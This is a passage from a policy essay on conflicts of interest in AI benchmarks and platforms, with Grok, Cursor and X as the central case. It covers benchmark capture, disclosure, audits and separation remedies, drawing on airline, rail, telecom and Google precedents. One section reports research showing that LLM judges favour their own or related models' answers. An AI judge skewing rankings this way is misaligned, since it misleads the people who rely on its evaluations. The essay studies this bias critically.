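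OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI arranged to withhold some solutions as a check. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. But an outsider could not tell whether these factors or training on the answers explained the difference between the December and April results, which is why the secrecy was damaging.

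Expensive tests need funding and AI companies have the money, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The mathematicians and the public could have judged the result much better if they had known who was paying and who had seen the answers.

The concern with Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also writes tests for their models, is that Meta owns almost half of it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work. Scale had helped create *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions, before Meta invested, so Meta's stake can't have influenced the original questions, but SWE-Bench Pro came out after the investment.

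Meta can't outvote Scale's other shareholders, but it benefits if Scale becomes more valuable, and Scale has a reason to keep its largest investor happy. Their link is weaker than the one between SpaceX and Cursor. Scale also doesn't produce all the published scores. When Cursor launched Grok 4.5, it compared the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with scores that rival developers had reported for their own models. Several companies can therefore run the same test, each with its own settings and its own reason to publish a high score.

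Google has owned Kaggle since 2017. In August 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena with a chess tournament between language models. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came third. Chess leaves the host little room to favour anyone once play begins, because the rules determine who wins and anyone can replay the moves. But Google has a say in which games the models play, and it may know which ones suit its models because its researchers have spent years building game-playing AI.

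### A model of benchmark capture

Whoever chooses a test's tasks can change the ranking without falsifying any scores. Suppose a company's model completes 80% of editing tasks and 40% of bug-fixing tasks, while a rival completes 60% and 70%. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the rival wins by 65% to 60%. If editing makes up 70% of the tasks, the company wins by 68% to 63%. Programmers could reasonably disagree about which mix better represents their work.

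Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into an economic model. A model's published score equals its true quality plus bias and random noise. Each task j has a weight, which a company can influence:

weight of task j = original weight + λ × ℓ × a

Here ℓ is the effort the company puts into influencing the test, a is positive if the task suits the company's model, and λ measures how easily outsiders can influence the test's designers. The company gains from a higher score but pays for the effort, so it increases its effort until a little more would cost more than it brings in.

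Esposito and Zhang conclude that companies have more reason to influence a test when more money or regulatory approval depends on the score, and when its designers are easier to influence. The simplest way to weight a task in the score is to include it or leave it out, which gives it a weight of one or zero. Deciding when to retire an old task means deciding when its weight drops to zero.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper doesn't measure how often capture happens. Its data cover what expert evaluators earn and come from micro1, a company that supplies them. These data support the paper's separate argument that people who can write very hard questions are scarce.

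The model is still useful for comparing owners. An outside company has to persuade or pay a benchmark's designers, whereas an integrated owner employs them and can influence them very easily, so λ is about as high as it can be. The weights can also shift unintentionally if engineers favour the kinds of task they know best.

Publishing every task would expose any bias in their selection, but it would also let developers train on them. Esposito and Zhang therefore distinguish between revealing the tasks and revealing the procedure, which includes who chose the tasks, how they chose them, and how they checked for contamination. Cursor could publish much more about its procedure without giving away any answers.

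Keeping tasks secret doesn't always make scores more useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI developers competing for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. The developers could see benchmark scores but not their customers' true satisfaction. Replacing public benchmarks with partly secret ones brought scores closer to satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened the gap on a few because the secret part gave more credit to skills that customers cared less about. This suggests that a secret test with badly chosen tasks can mislead people even when nobody cheats, though the researchers present their simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its results depend on the customer needs they assumed.

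### AI models that judge other models

Many requests have no single right answer, and human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model to decide which of two answers is better, as in ArenaHard. If the judge and one of the models being compared come from the same company, the judge may be biased toward that company's answers even if nobody instructed it to be.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used summaries of news articles to test whether language models favour their own writing. GPT-4 picked its own summary out of a pair about 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It also tended to rate its own summaries higher than human readers did. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and found that the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred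 its own work.

Those models are now old, and the experiment could not completely rule out that they preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was correct. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But strong models were also especially likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Letting the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the problem.

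In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared AI judges' scores with human ratings of the same answers to separate the judges' bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models from the same company, higher than the human ratings justified. The size of the bias varied between judges, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

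A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "preference leakage" in a paper of the same name. They trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, then had the three larger models judge the small models' answers. Each judge tended to favour the small model trained on its own answers. The judges were poor at recognising that model's writing, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on recognition, and removing names from the answers would not solve the problem.

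This statistical bias comes from the judge's training and appears even when a university with no stake in the result runs the test. If a professor used GPT-4o to compare OpenAI's models with Google's, the ranking could favour OpenAI's models without OpenAI's involvement. Deliberate favouritism requires someone to choose a judge, task or setting because it helps a particular company. If a company that owns both the model and the grading platform learned that its judge favoured its own model, and kept using that judge for published rankings, the favouritism would become deliberate.

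Swapping the judges can help separate a judge's bias from other reasons a model scores well. Suppose company A's judge picks A's answers over B's in 58% of comparisons, while company B's judge picks A's in 46% of the same comparisons. At least one judge must be biased, and the choice of judge changes the result by 12 points. Human ratings of a sample could show which judge is further from people's opinions. If A's model still does unusually well with human raters, the advantage must come from something other than the AI judge. A's model could be better, or A could have chosen tasks that suit it, and changing the judge wouldn't show which.

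## Rules that leave the ownership in place

A government can let one company keep both an AI model and the platform that grades it, but regulate how the company runs them. Competition lawyers call this a conduct remedy. Such a rule could require SpaceX to disclose its stake in a ranking, keep rivals' data away from the engineers who train Grok, treat every model in Grok Build's menu alike, or let outside auditors check its scores. SpaceX would still profit from favouring Grok, so someone would have to keep checking that it followed the rule.

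### Disclosure

Disclosure addresses misplaced trust. A programmer who knows that SpaceX owns both Grok and CursorBench can be more sceptical of a high score for Grok. Disclosure is also easy, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it.

But readers may not know how sceptical to be, and the warning can change the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the advice, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and the researchers disclosed this to only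 some of the estimators.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results:

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
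| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the researchers disclosed the conflict, advisers inflated their advice by another $4, but estimators moved only about $2.50 further away from the advice. The average estimate was then almost exactly right, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out, and individual estimators were further off than before.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

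The coin experiment has two weaknesses. Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and the drop in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated local house prices. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

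Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point applies to AI benchmarks, where a slanted choice of tasks is more likely than an outright lie.

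A specific disclosure is more useful than a general one. A reader who knows only that SpaceX owns Cursor can't tell how much to discount Grok's score. Cursor disclosed in a footnote that Grok 4.5's training data included Cursor's own code, so readers knew which score to distrust and why, though not by how much.

### Walls inside the company

An internal wall is a rule that stops staff or data from moving between two parts of a company. It is meant to keep one business from misusing information that the other collects. SpaceX could bar the people who train Grok from seeing CursorBench's tasks or the answers that rivals' models give in Grok Build. A wall around Cursor's codebase might have prevented the Grok 4.5 accident.

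Keeping files apart does not protect staff from pressure. Around 2000, many investment banks sought business from companies whose shares their analysts rated. Cain reports that Enron paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy". Some of them may simply have believed Enron's accounts, which misled everyone about its profits. But one company's fraud can't explain the change across the market, where the ratio of "buy" to "sell" ratings rose from about six to one in the early 1990s to 50 to one by the end of the decade. Rising share prices may explain part of that increase.

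An information wall between the model team and the grading team is weakest at the top of the company, where the same person sets budgets and bonuses for both. At SpaceX that person is ultimately Musk. Outsiders also can't see whether the wall is working, and a leak is hard to undo once a model has trained on the data.

### How airlines ranked their own flights

A duty of equal treatment addresses self-preferencing and foreclosure by requiring the owner to serve rivals on the same terms as its own business. The closest precedent for AI comes from U.S. airlines, which owned the computer systems that travel agents used to compare flights.

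Airlines began installing these systems in travel agencies in the mid-1970s. Each system listed competitors' flights too, because no airline flew everywhere and few agencies had more than one system. By the mid-1980s, agencies using Sabre, American's system, accounted for 43% of the industry's revenue, and agencies using Apollo, United's system, accounted for another 27%.

Airlines that owned reservation systems put their own flights first. *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, gives a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's above it. The screen still shows the true times, but it fits only eight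 flights, so penalties like this could push a rival's flight onto the next screen.

*Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, describes a 1983 analysis for United. The analysis estimated that United earned 13% more from a travel agency that used its Apollo system than it would have if the agency had used another airline's system. United later put its profit from such extra sales at about $42 million for 1978 to 1984, assuming that a tenth of the extra revenue was profit. That implies more than $400 million in extra sales. GAO thought the data too poor to settle on a figure, and some of the sales may have come from agents' loyalty to the airline that supplied their system.

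### The 1984 rules and how the owners adapted

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, imposed rules on the airlines that owned reservation systems. The rules took effect in November 1984 and required the owners to rank flights neutrally, charge every airline the same booking fees, and share the systems' booking data at a reasonable price. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

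United and American complied with the ban on unequal fees by setting high uniform fees. Some airlines' fees more than tripled, though others fell. The ban was supposed to protect Republic Airlines, but Republic challenged it in court because its own fees had risen. Uniform fees can still be excessive, and GAO could not tell whether these were.

The owners also kept advantages unrelated to the order in which flights were listed. Each system gave travel agents better information about the last available seats on its owner's planes and could print the owner's boarding passes. An agency that left United's or American's system early had to pay 80% of the fees remaining on its contract.

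In the 1990s the airlines that by then jointly owned Apollo tilted its ranking more subtly. They agreed on a display that favoured connecting flights, which big airlines with hubs mostly sold, over flights that made one stop without a change of plane. An Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank could appear well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated that this would cost it $15 million a year. The ranking rule did not mention any airline, so a check for a bonus given to United by name would have found nothing. The regulator responded with a further rule on displays, published in the Federal Register (1997).

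Some economists and lawyers, including Boudreaux et al. (1992) in *Beneficent Bias*, argued against regulating computer reservation systems. Other critics told regulators that a flight's position on the screen would not affect bookings, or that a disadvantaged airline could pay for a better position. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) rejected these arguments, citing evidence of past bias. Travel agents worked under time pressure and tended to book one of the first flights they saw. Their customers never saw the screen, so they could not tell why they had ended up on a worse flight.

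The same document ended most of the rules on 31 January 2004 and the ban on biased displays six months later. By 2003 every US airline had sold its stake in the systems, and airlines were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department thought systems would still be tempted to bias their displays, since an independent system could sell the top positions to whichever airline paid most, but it expected travellers and agents to have enough other places to look soon. The Department of Justice wanted close scrutiny of any airline that tried to buy a stake again.

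A disclosure requirement has since replaced the ban. The current rule in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, requires a system that favours particular airlines to display a notice of this at the top of every page of results.

The 1984 rules seem to have stopped the crudest bias, but the regulator had to keep revising them as long as the owners had a reason to look for gaps. Grok Build's Auto setting would be harder to police than Apollo, because a programmer using Auto sees only one model's answer, while a travel agent using Apollo could see the departure times and ask for the next screen.

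### Who pays the auditor

Outside auditors can check company claims that users can't check themselves, but they are less useful when the company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit for soot and dust, while independent engineers who took the same measurements found 59% over it.

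Working with the state's regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other factories paid an average of 24,000, which was often too little to cover real measurements. Engineers rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees and inaccurate ones as little as 35,000.

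Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, probably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

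Some false reporting remained, and the experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the rechecks. Rechecking a fifth of the readings makes routine cheating risky. Engineers have a 20% chance of rechecking any one false reading, but an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

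Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them three years later, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the guidelines make random assignment compulsory.

The United States changed much less after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the consulting that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors'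 incentives.

The American rules applied to all public companies at once, so there was no comparison group like Gujarat's to show how much they improved audits. Some auditors still cheated. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of the audits that the new board planned to inspect. AI developers would have the same reason to want an auditor's secret test questions.

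### What European rules require of AI companies

The EU's Digital Markets Act bans biased rankings and forbids gatekeepers such as Amazon from using their business customers' private data to compete with them. Gatekeepers also need users' consent to combine personal data from separate services, which acts as a kind of information barrier between those services.

These duties cover AI assistants only in part. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the European Commission has to designate each service. Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (May 2026) that the Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services. An assistant built into a designated service may still fall under that service's duties, though the Commission used ordinary competition law when Meta blocked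 rival assistants from WhatsApp. The Act has so far not applied to X, because the Commission decided in October 2024 that X was not an important enough route between businesses and their customers to count as a gatekeeper.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a suitable evaluator. xAI signed this chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

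These evaluations concern severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator could assess those dangers thoroughly without checking whether CursorBench favours Grok. The developer also appoints the evaluator, which is the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned.

Evaluators could at least publicly disclose who paid for a test, who saw the answers and who could have blocked the results. Ramzanali and Wheeler's article ends with a note that Google donates to the Brookings Institution, which published the article. The article criticises Google, so the note does little to weaken its credibility. A similar note about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath would have mattered far more. Disclosure only works if people do it, and Cain cites a survey that found authors disclosed less than 1% of conflicts in scientific articles.

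### The "AI Neutrality" proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a US law modelled on the rules for telephone companies. It would ban a company that sells access to an AI model from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers, including businesses it owns. The ban would cover price, speed, reliability and access to new versions.

The draft text would also bar a provider from giving its own apps priority when computing power is scarce, charging customers for using several models at once, or using an app's private business information to compete with that app. It would require the provider to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the law, but they also suggest regulation by the Federal Trade Commission, court orders in competition cases, and voluntary commitments.

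Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Anthropic, which gave Windsurf less than five days' notice in 2025 before cutting off its direct access to some Claude models. They say their draft law would have prevented this. The draft applies less clearly to OpenAI's dispute with Cursor. OpenAI could argue that a customer whose owner had admitted breaking OpenAI's terms was not "similarly situated" to other customers, a phrase the draft does not define. The draft also does not mention distillation. Its exception for fraud and security threats is badly worded. Read literally, it says that a provider need not protect against fraud, but Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that a provider may refuse service to protect against fraud.

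The proposal covers only some of the conflicts at SpaceX. It would require SpaceX to sell Grok to competing code editors on the same terms that Grok Build gets. But it protects apps that buy models rather than developers who want their models included in an app, so it would not clearly stop Auto from choosing Grok over a better model. A rival developer could try to use its clause against giving anyone an "undue or unreasonable preference", although a court might well apply it only to customers. The proposal does not seem to cover CursorBench or X's feed.

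### Whether such rules are worth the cost

The Department of Justice told airline regulators in 2003 that rules like these make sense only when companies have lasting market power and the rules will work without imposing large costs. By that standard, the case for regulating Grok Build's menu is weak as long as programmers can easily switch to another editor.

Regulators may also be too slow. The Department of Transportation proposed its fix for Apollo's display in August 1996 and adopted it almost 16 months later. Cursor released several versions of CursorBench in 2026, so a rule about one version's tasks could be out of date before it took effect. Someone also has to decide which differences in treatment are reasonable. A slower response from Claude than from Grok could result from sabotage, a shortage of chips or a harder question.

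Supporters of conduct rules can reply that checking need not be expensive. At the costs Cursor reports for Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, running 1,000 tasks on both models would cost about $14,000, plus staff costs. That many tasks is enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points in the models' success rates. An auditor who drew the tasks at random from Auto's records could see whether Auto was sending work to the weaker model. Getting those records would be harder, because they contain customers' private code.

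A regulator doesn't need to prove market power to act against a misleading ranking. Regulators banned biased flight displays partly under a separate power to stop deceptive practices. If SpaceX tells programmers that Auto picks the best model for the task, but it picks the one that earns SpaceX the most, they have a complaint even if they could switch to a dozen other editors.

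## Separating the model from the platform

Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids one company from owning two particular businesses. Under such an order, SpaceX might have to sell X to an owner with no stake in Grok. A milder version, functional separation, lets a company keep both businesses if it runs them as separate affiliates with their own managers, staff and accounts.

### The case for separation

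A conduct rule leaves the owner with a motive to favour its own product, so a regulator has to catch it each time. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) for removing that motive instead. In the earlier calculation of when distortion is worthwhile, a conduct rule is meant to raise p, the chance of exposure, whereas separation cuts G, the gain from distortion, to roughly zero. Monitoring the owner then matters much less.

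Khan describes a conduct rule from Google's purchase of ITA, which made flight-search software that rival travel sites used. The Justice Department allowed the deal on condition that Google restrict internal access to those rivals' data. No outsider knows whether the restriction worked, and Google shut the service down a year after the condition expired.

Khan would separate only dominant platforms that rivals can't avoid and that are likely to stay dominant. A grocer that sells its own brand of soup doesn't qualify. X also looks like a weak candidate, since the European Commission decided that it was not an important enough route to customers to regulate as a gatekeeper. So does Grok Build, because programmers can switch editors. Google Search and WhatsApp come closer to meeting Khan's criteria.

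### What separation can cost

Separation can raise prices when two companies each add a profit margin to the same product. Suppose a coding tool relies on one model, which costs 20 cents per task to run, and programmers buy 100 − P million tasks a month at a price of P cents. A company that owns both the tool and the model earns the most by charging 60 cents, selling 40 million tasks and making $16 million a month.

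If separate companies own the model and the tool, the model's maker earns the most by charging the tool's owner 60 cents per task, and the tool's owner then earns the most by charging programmers 80 cents. They sell 20 million tasks and make a combined profit of $12 million, which is a quarter less than a single owner would make, while programmers pay a third more.

This problem shrinks when several models compete. If a rival offered an equally good model for 21 cents, the tool would charge programmers about 60 cents again. The two companies could also agree on a fixed monthly fee and a low price per task.

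Khan accepts that integration can save money, and that a platform will invest less in markets it can't enter. She expects more innovation from outsiders in return, though the balance probably varies by industry. The law professor Daniel Sokol objects that investors fund start-ups partly because they hope to sell them to large technology companies. Khan replies that most buyers would remain. Her reply is less reassuring for a company as expensive as Cursor, because many of the buyers who could afford $60 billion already own an AI model or a large platform.

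Someone also has to decide where the model business ends and the platform business begins. Microsoft once argued that its web browser was part of Windows, and the court asked whether customers wanted to choose a browser separately. X's ranking model is similarly hard to classify. It uses the design of a Grok language model but chooses posts for the platform, so a court could reasonably assign it to either business.

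### Railways and coal

By 1900, six companies owned 90% of America's anthracite, a hard coal, and railways controlled both the coal and the tracks. Independent mine operators complained that the railways wouldn't give them enough wagons. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying goods, other than timber, that they had produced or in which they had any interest, "direct or indirect".

The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1909 but read it narrowly. A railway could still carry its own coal if it sold the coal before the journey, and it could carry coal from a genuinely separate company whose shares it owned. Justice Harlan warned in dissent that railways would defeat the law "by one device or another".

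Railways tried several ways around the 1906 ban on carrying goods they owned. One ran its coal company like a department, which the Supreme Court ruled illegal in 1911. Another spun off its coal business, but the two companies shared directors and an office, and their contract effectively stopped the coal company from dealing with anyone else. The Court ruled in 1915 that they were not trading at arm's length. In 1920 it ordered a railway and a coal company under one holding company to separate completely. It relied partly on antitrust law, because the ban covered ownership but not exclusive contracts.

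Closing these gaps took 14 years, and railways continued to dominate coal afterwards. Khan reports that some observers blamed J.P. Morgan and other bankers who controlled interests in both industries. The 1909 reading would also have worked poorly for Musk's companies, because X and xAI were legally separate until March 2025 even though Musk controlled both.

### Banks and other businesses

A bank that owns a copper company can refuse loans to that company's competitors, or lend to manufacturers on condition that they buy its copper. In 1956 Congress barred companies that controlled two or more banks from buying most other kinds of business, and gave them two years to sell any they already owned. The law did not cover companies with only one bank. By 1970 the six largest US banks had reorganised to use this loophole, and Congress then closed it.

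The separation of banking from commerce has lasted, but it has weakened. Walmart gave up its plan to open a bank in 2007 after widespread opposition. But the Federal Reserve had begun loosening the rules in the late 1990s, and by 2013 some of the largest banks were storing aluminium and supplying crude oil.

It is hard to say how much biased lending the law prevented. Lawmakers chose a ban partly because they thought regulators could not detect subtle bias in loans, and researchers would have the same difficulty. Some scholars want to relax the ban. Mehrsa Baradaran has argued that letting commercial companies own banks could make the banking system safer.

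### Telephones and television

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried functional separation on telephone companies in 1971. Most of the larger ones could sell data processing only through an affiliate with its own accounts, managers, staff and equipment. In 1980 the FCC changed how it distinguished data processing from communication because many new services mixed the two. In 1986 it replaced separation with rules on equal access, having concluded that its earlier approach had deprived the public of efficiency and innovation. An appeals court twice found that the FCC had not properly justified the change.

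AT&T owned local telephone networks, a long-distance service and an equipment maker. Rival long-distance companies needed its local lines to reach customers, and the government accused AT&T of denying them connections and giving them worse maintenance. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. Those companies had to stay out of certain other markets and offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's.

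Judge Harold Greene supervised the AT&T settlement for 12 years, although Khan presents separation as a rule that needs no constant monitoring. Congress replaced the settlement in 1996, and waves of mergers followed. Because the settlement both changed ownership and required equal access, any later fall in prices or rise in innovation can't be credited to the break-up alone.

One of Greene's additions addressed a conflict of interest much like X's. It barred AT&T from electronic publishing for seven years because the company could have given its own news priority over that of publishers who depended on its lines. An appeals court later rejected a similar restriction on the local companies because there was no specific evidence that they had abused their position in that market.

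Between 1957 and 1968, independent producers' share of prime-time programming on the three big television networks fell from 33% to 4%. In 1970 the FCC barred the networks from taking a financial interest in independent producers' shows and from selling reruns of their own shows to other stations. By 1990 the number of independent stations had risen from 65 to 340, and the networks' share of the prime-time audience had fallen from 90% to about 62%.

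Khan counts this as a success, but cable, satellite television and video recorders spread during the same years, and there is no similar country or region without the rules to compare against. The FCC cited those technologies when it ended the rules in 1995.

### Why Google kept Chrome

In 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, whose default setting accounts for about 20% of US searches. The court refused to order the sale in its *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025.

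The court held that a break-up requires a clear causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google had broken the law through its contracts, not by owning Chrome, and it had also kept its lead through lawful means such as better search results. The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail, and its own economist expected a sale of Chrome to shift only about 7% of the market to rivals.

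The court also thought selling Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies on Google's computing systems, security and engineers, and over 80% of its users live outside the United States, the market at issue in the case.

Instead, the court imposed a six-year ban on exclusive deals, including deals for Google's Gemini app. Google can't require phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store, or stop them from offering a rival's AI. It may still pay for placement, but can't make those payments depend on keeping its products in place for more than a year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors.

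AI affected the ruling because the court saw chatbots as the first real threat to Google's search business in over a decade and found the AI market itself "highly competitive". New developers were raising money easily, and no model held a large lead in quality for long. But usage was much less even. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the US market in December 2024.

The government also wanted to stop Google from favouring its own AI products. The court refused, partly because Google's competitors do the same, citing Grok's place on X as an example. It treated that arrangement as ordinary competition, although nobody had asked it to decide whether X treats Grok fairly.

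Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reported in March that the Justice Department and 35 states were appealing the case to seek a tougher remedy.

### Google's advertising business

Google's advertising case involved a more direct conflict of interest. Google runs both AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space, and DFP, the software many websites use to sell that space. In April 2025 another federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together (US Department of Justice, 2025, proposed judgment).

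The remedy again did not break up Google. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected a sale of AdX and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. She also refused to make Google publish the code that determines the winner of DFP's final auction. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) reports that she adopted most of the conduct rules that the two sides had proposed.

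After the closing arguments, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* predicted that pragmatism rather than idealism would decide the outcome. The court in the search case had seen AI as a threat to Google, but the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argued that in advertising, AI would probably strengthen Google's advantages over its rivals.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The Justice Department may still appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The European Commission disagrees with the American court and believes that only selling part of Google's advertising business would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) reports in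 *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

### Separating Grok from X

If an unrelated buyer owned X, X would no longer profit directly from Grok's success. It would lose its main reason to hide complaints about Grok or to respond slowly when Grok's outputs broke X's rules. Grok's developer would have less reason to train it to describe X favorably.

The buyer would have to be independent of Musk, because his control of both X and xAI linked them in practice even before they merged. Spinning X off to SpaceX's shareholders would achieve little if Musk kept most of the votes in both companies.

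Grok's developer could keep its privileged access to X's posts even if X and Grok had unrelated owners. Suppose exclusive access is worth $300 million a year to Grok's developer, and all its rivals together would pay $200 million a year for the same posts. A company that owns both X and Grok would keep the posts for Grok, because that is worth $100 million more than selling them. If X were independent, Grok's developer could offer it $250 million a year for exclusive rights. Both companies would be better off than if X sold to the rivals, so the rivals would still not get the posts.

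After a sale, rivals could try to outbid Grok's developer whenever the contract expired, and X would have no reason to turn down a better offer. But to open the data to everyone, a government would also have to ban exclusive contracts or require equal access, as the AT&T settlement did.

Other contracts could restore part of the conflict. If X received a share of every Grok subscription sold in its app, it would again earn more when users thought well of Grok. X would also still have reason to reward engagement, since it would continue to sell advertising.

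### Separating Grok from the coding tool

If Grok Build were independent of SpaceX, its owner would have no model of its own to favour in the Auto setting. Rival developers would also have less reason to fear that the owner was saving their models' answers to train Grok. OpenAI did not give notice that it would leave Cursor until after SpaceX bought the company, which suggests that ownership mattered to at least one supplier.

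Commissions could bring the favouritism back. In the earlier router example, an extra 3 cents per task made the tool's owner prefer its own model unless a rival model solved over 15 percentage points more of the tasks. If Grok's developer paid an independent tool a 3-cent commission for each task it sent to Grok, the tool would have the same incentive to favour Grok. Regulators had the same worry about airline reservation systems after the airlines sold them.

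Companies can also share data without common ownership. Cursor's data, accidentally including its own code, went into Grok 4.5 before the sale closed. The companies were already linked by SpaceX's option to buy Cursor, but a ban on the purchase alone would not have stopped them from working together.

Cursor was already training its own Composer models before SpaceX became involved. Selling the tool would therefore replace a large conflict with a smaller one, unless the rule also barred coding tools from offering their own models. Such a ban would make those models harder to improve, because an outside developer would have needed a contract to get the feedback that improved Cursor's Tab model.

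### Separating Grok from the benchmark

CursorBench would be much easier to separate than X or the coding tool. It is a set of tasks with some software to run them, so moving it to an independent organisation would raise few of the problems the court saw in selling Chrome. The new owner would gain nothing from choosing tasks that suited Grok, or from delaying a revision that would lower its score.

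Under a new owner, the platform would still need tasks and money. The tasks now come from Cursor's engineers, so the new owner would have to buy them from SpaceX or find another source. If SpaceX kept supplying them, it could still influence the ranking by choosing which tasks to send. It would also know the answers and might train its model on them.

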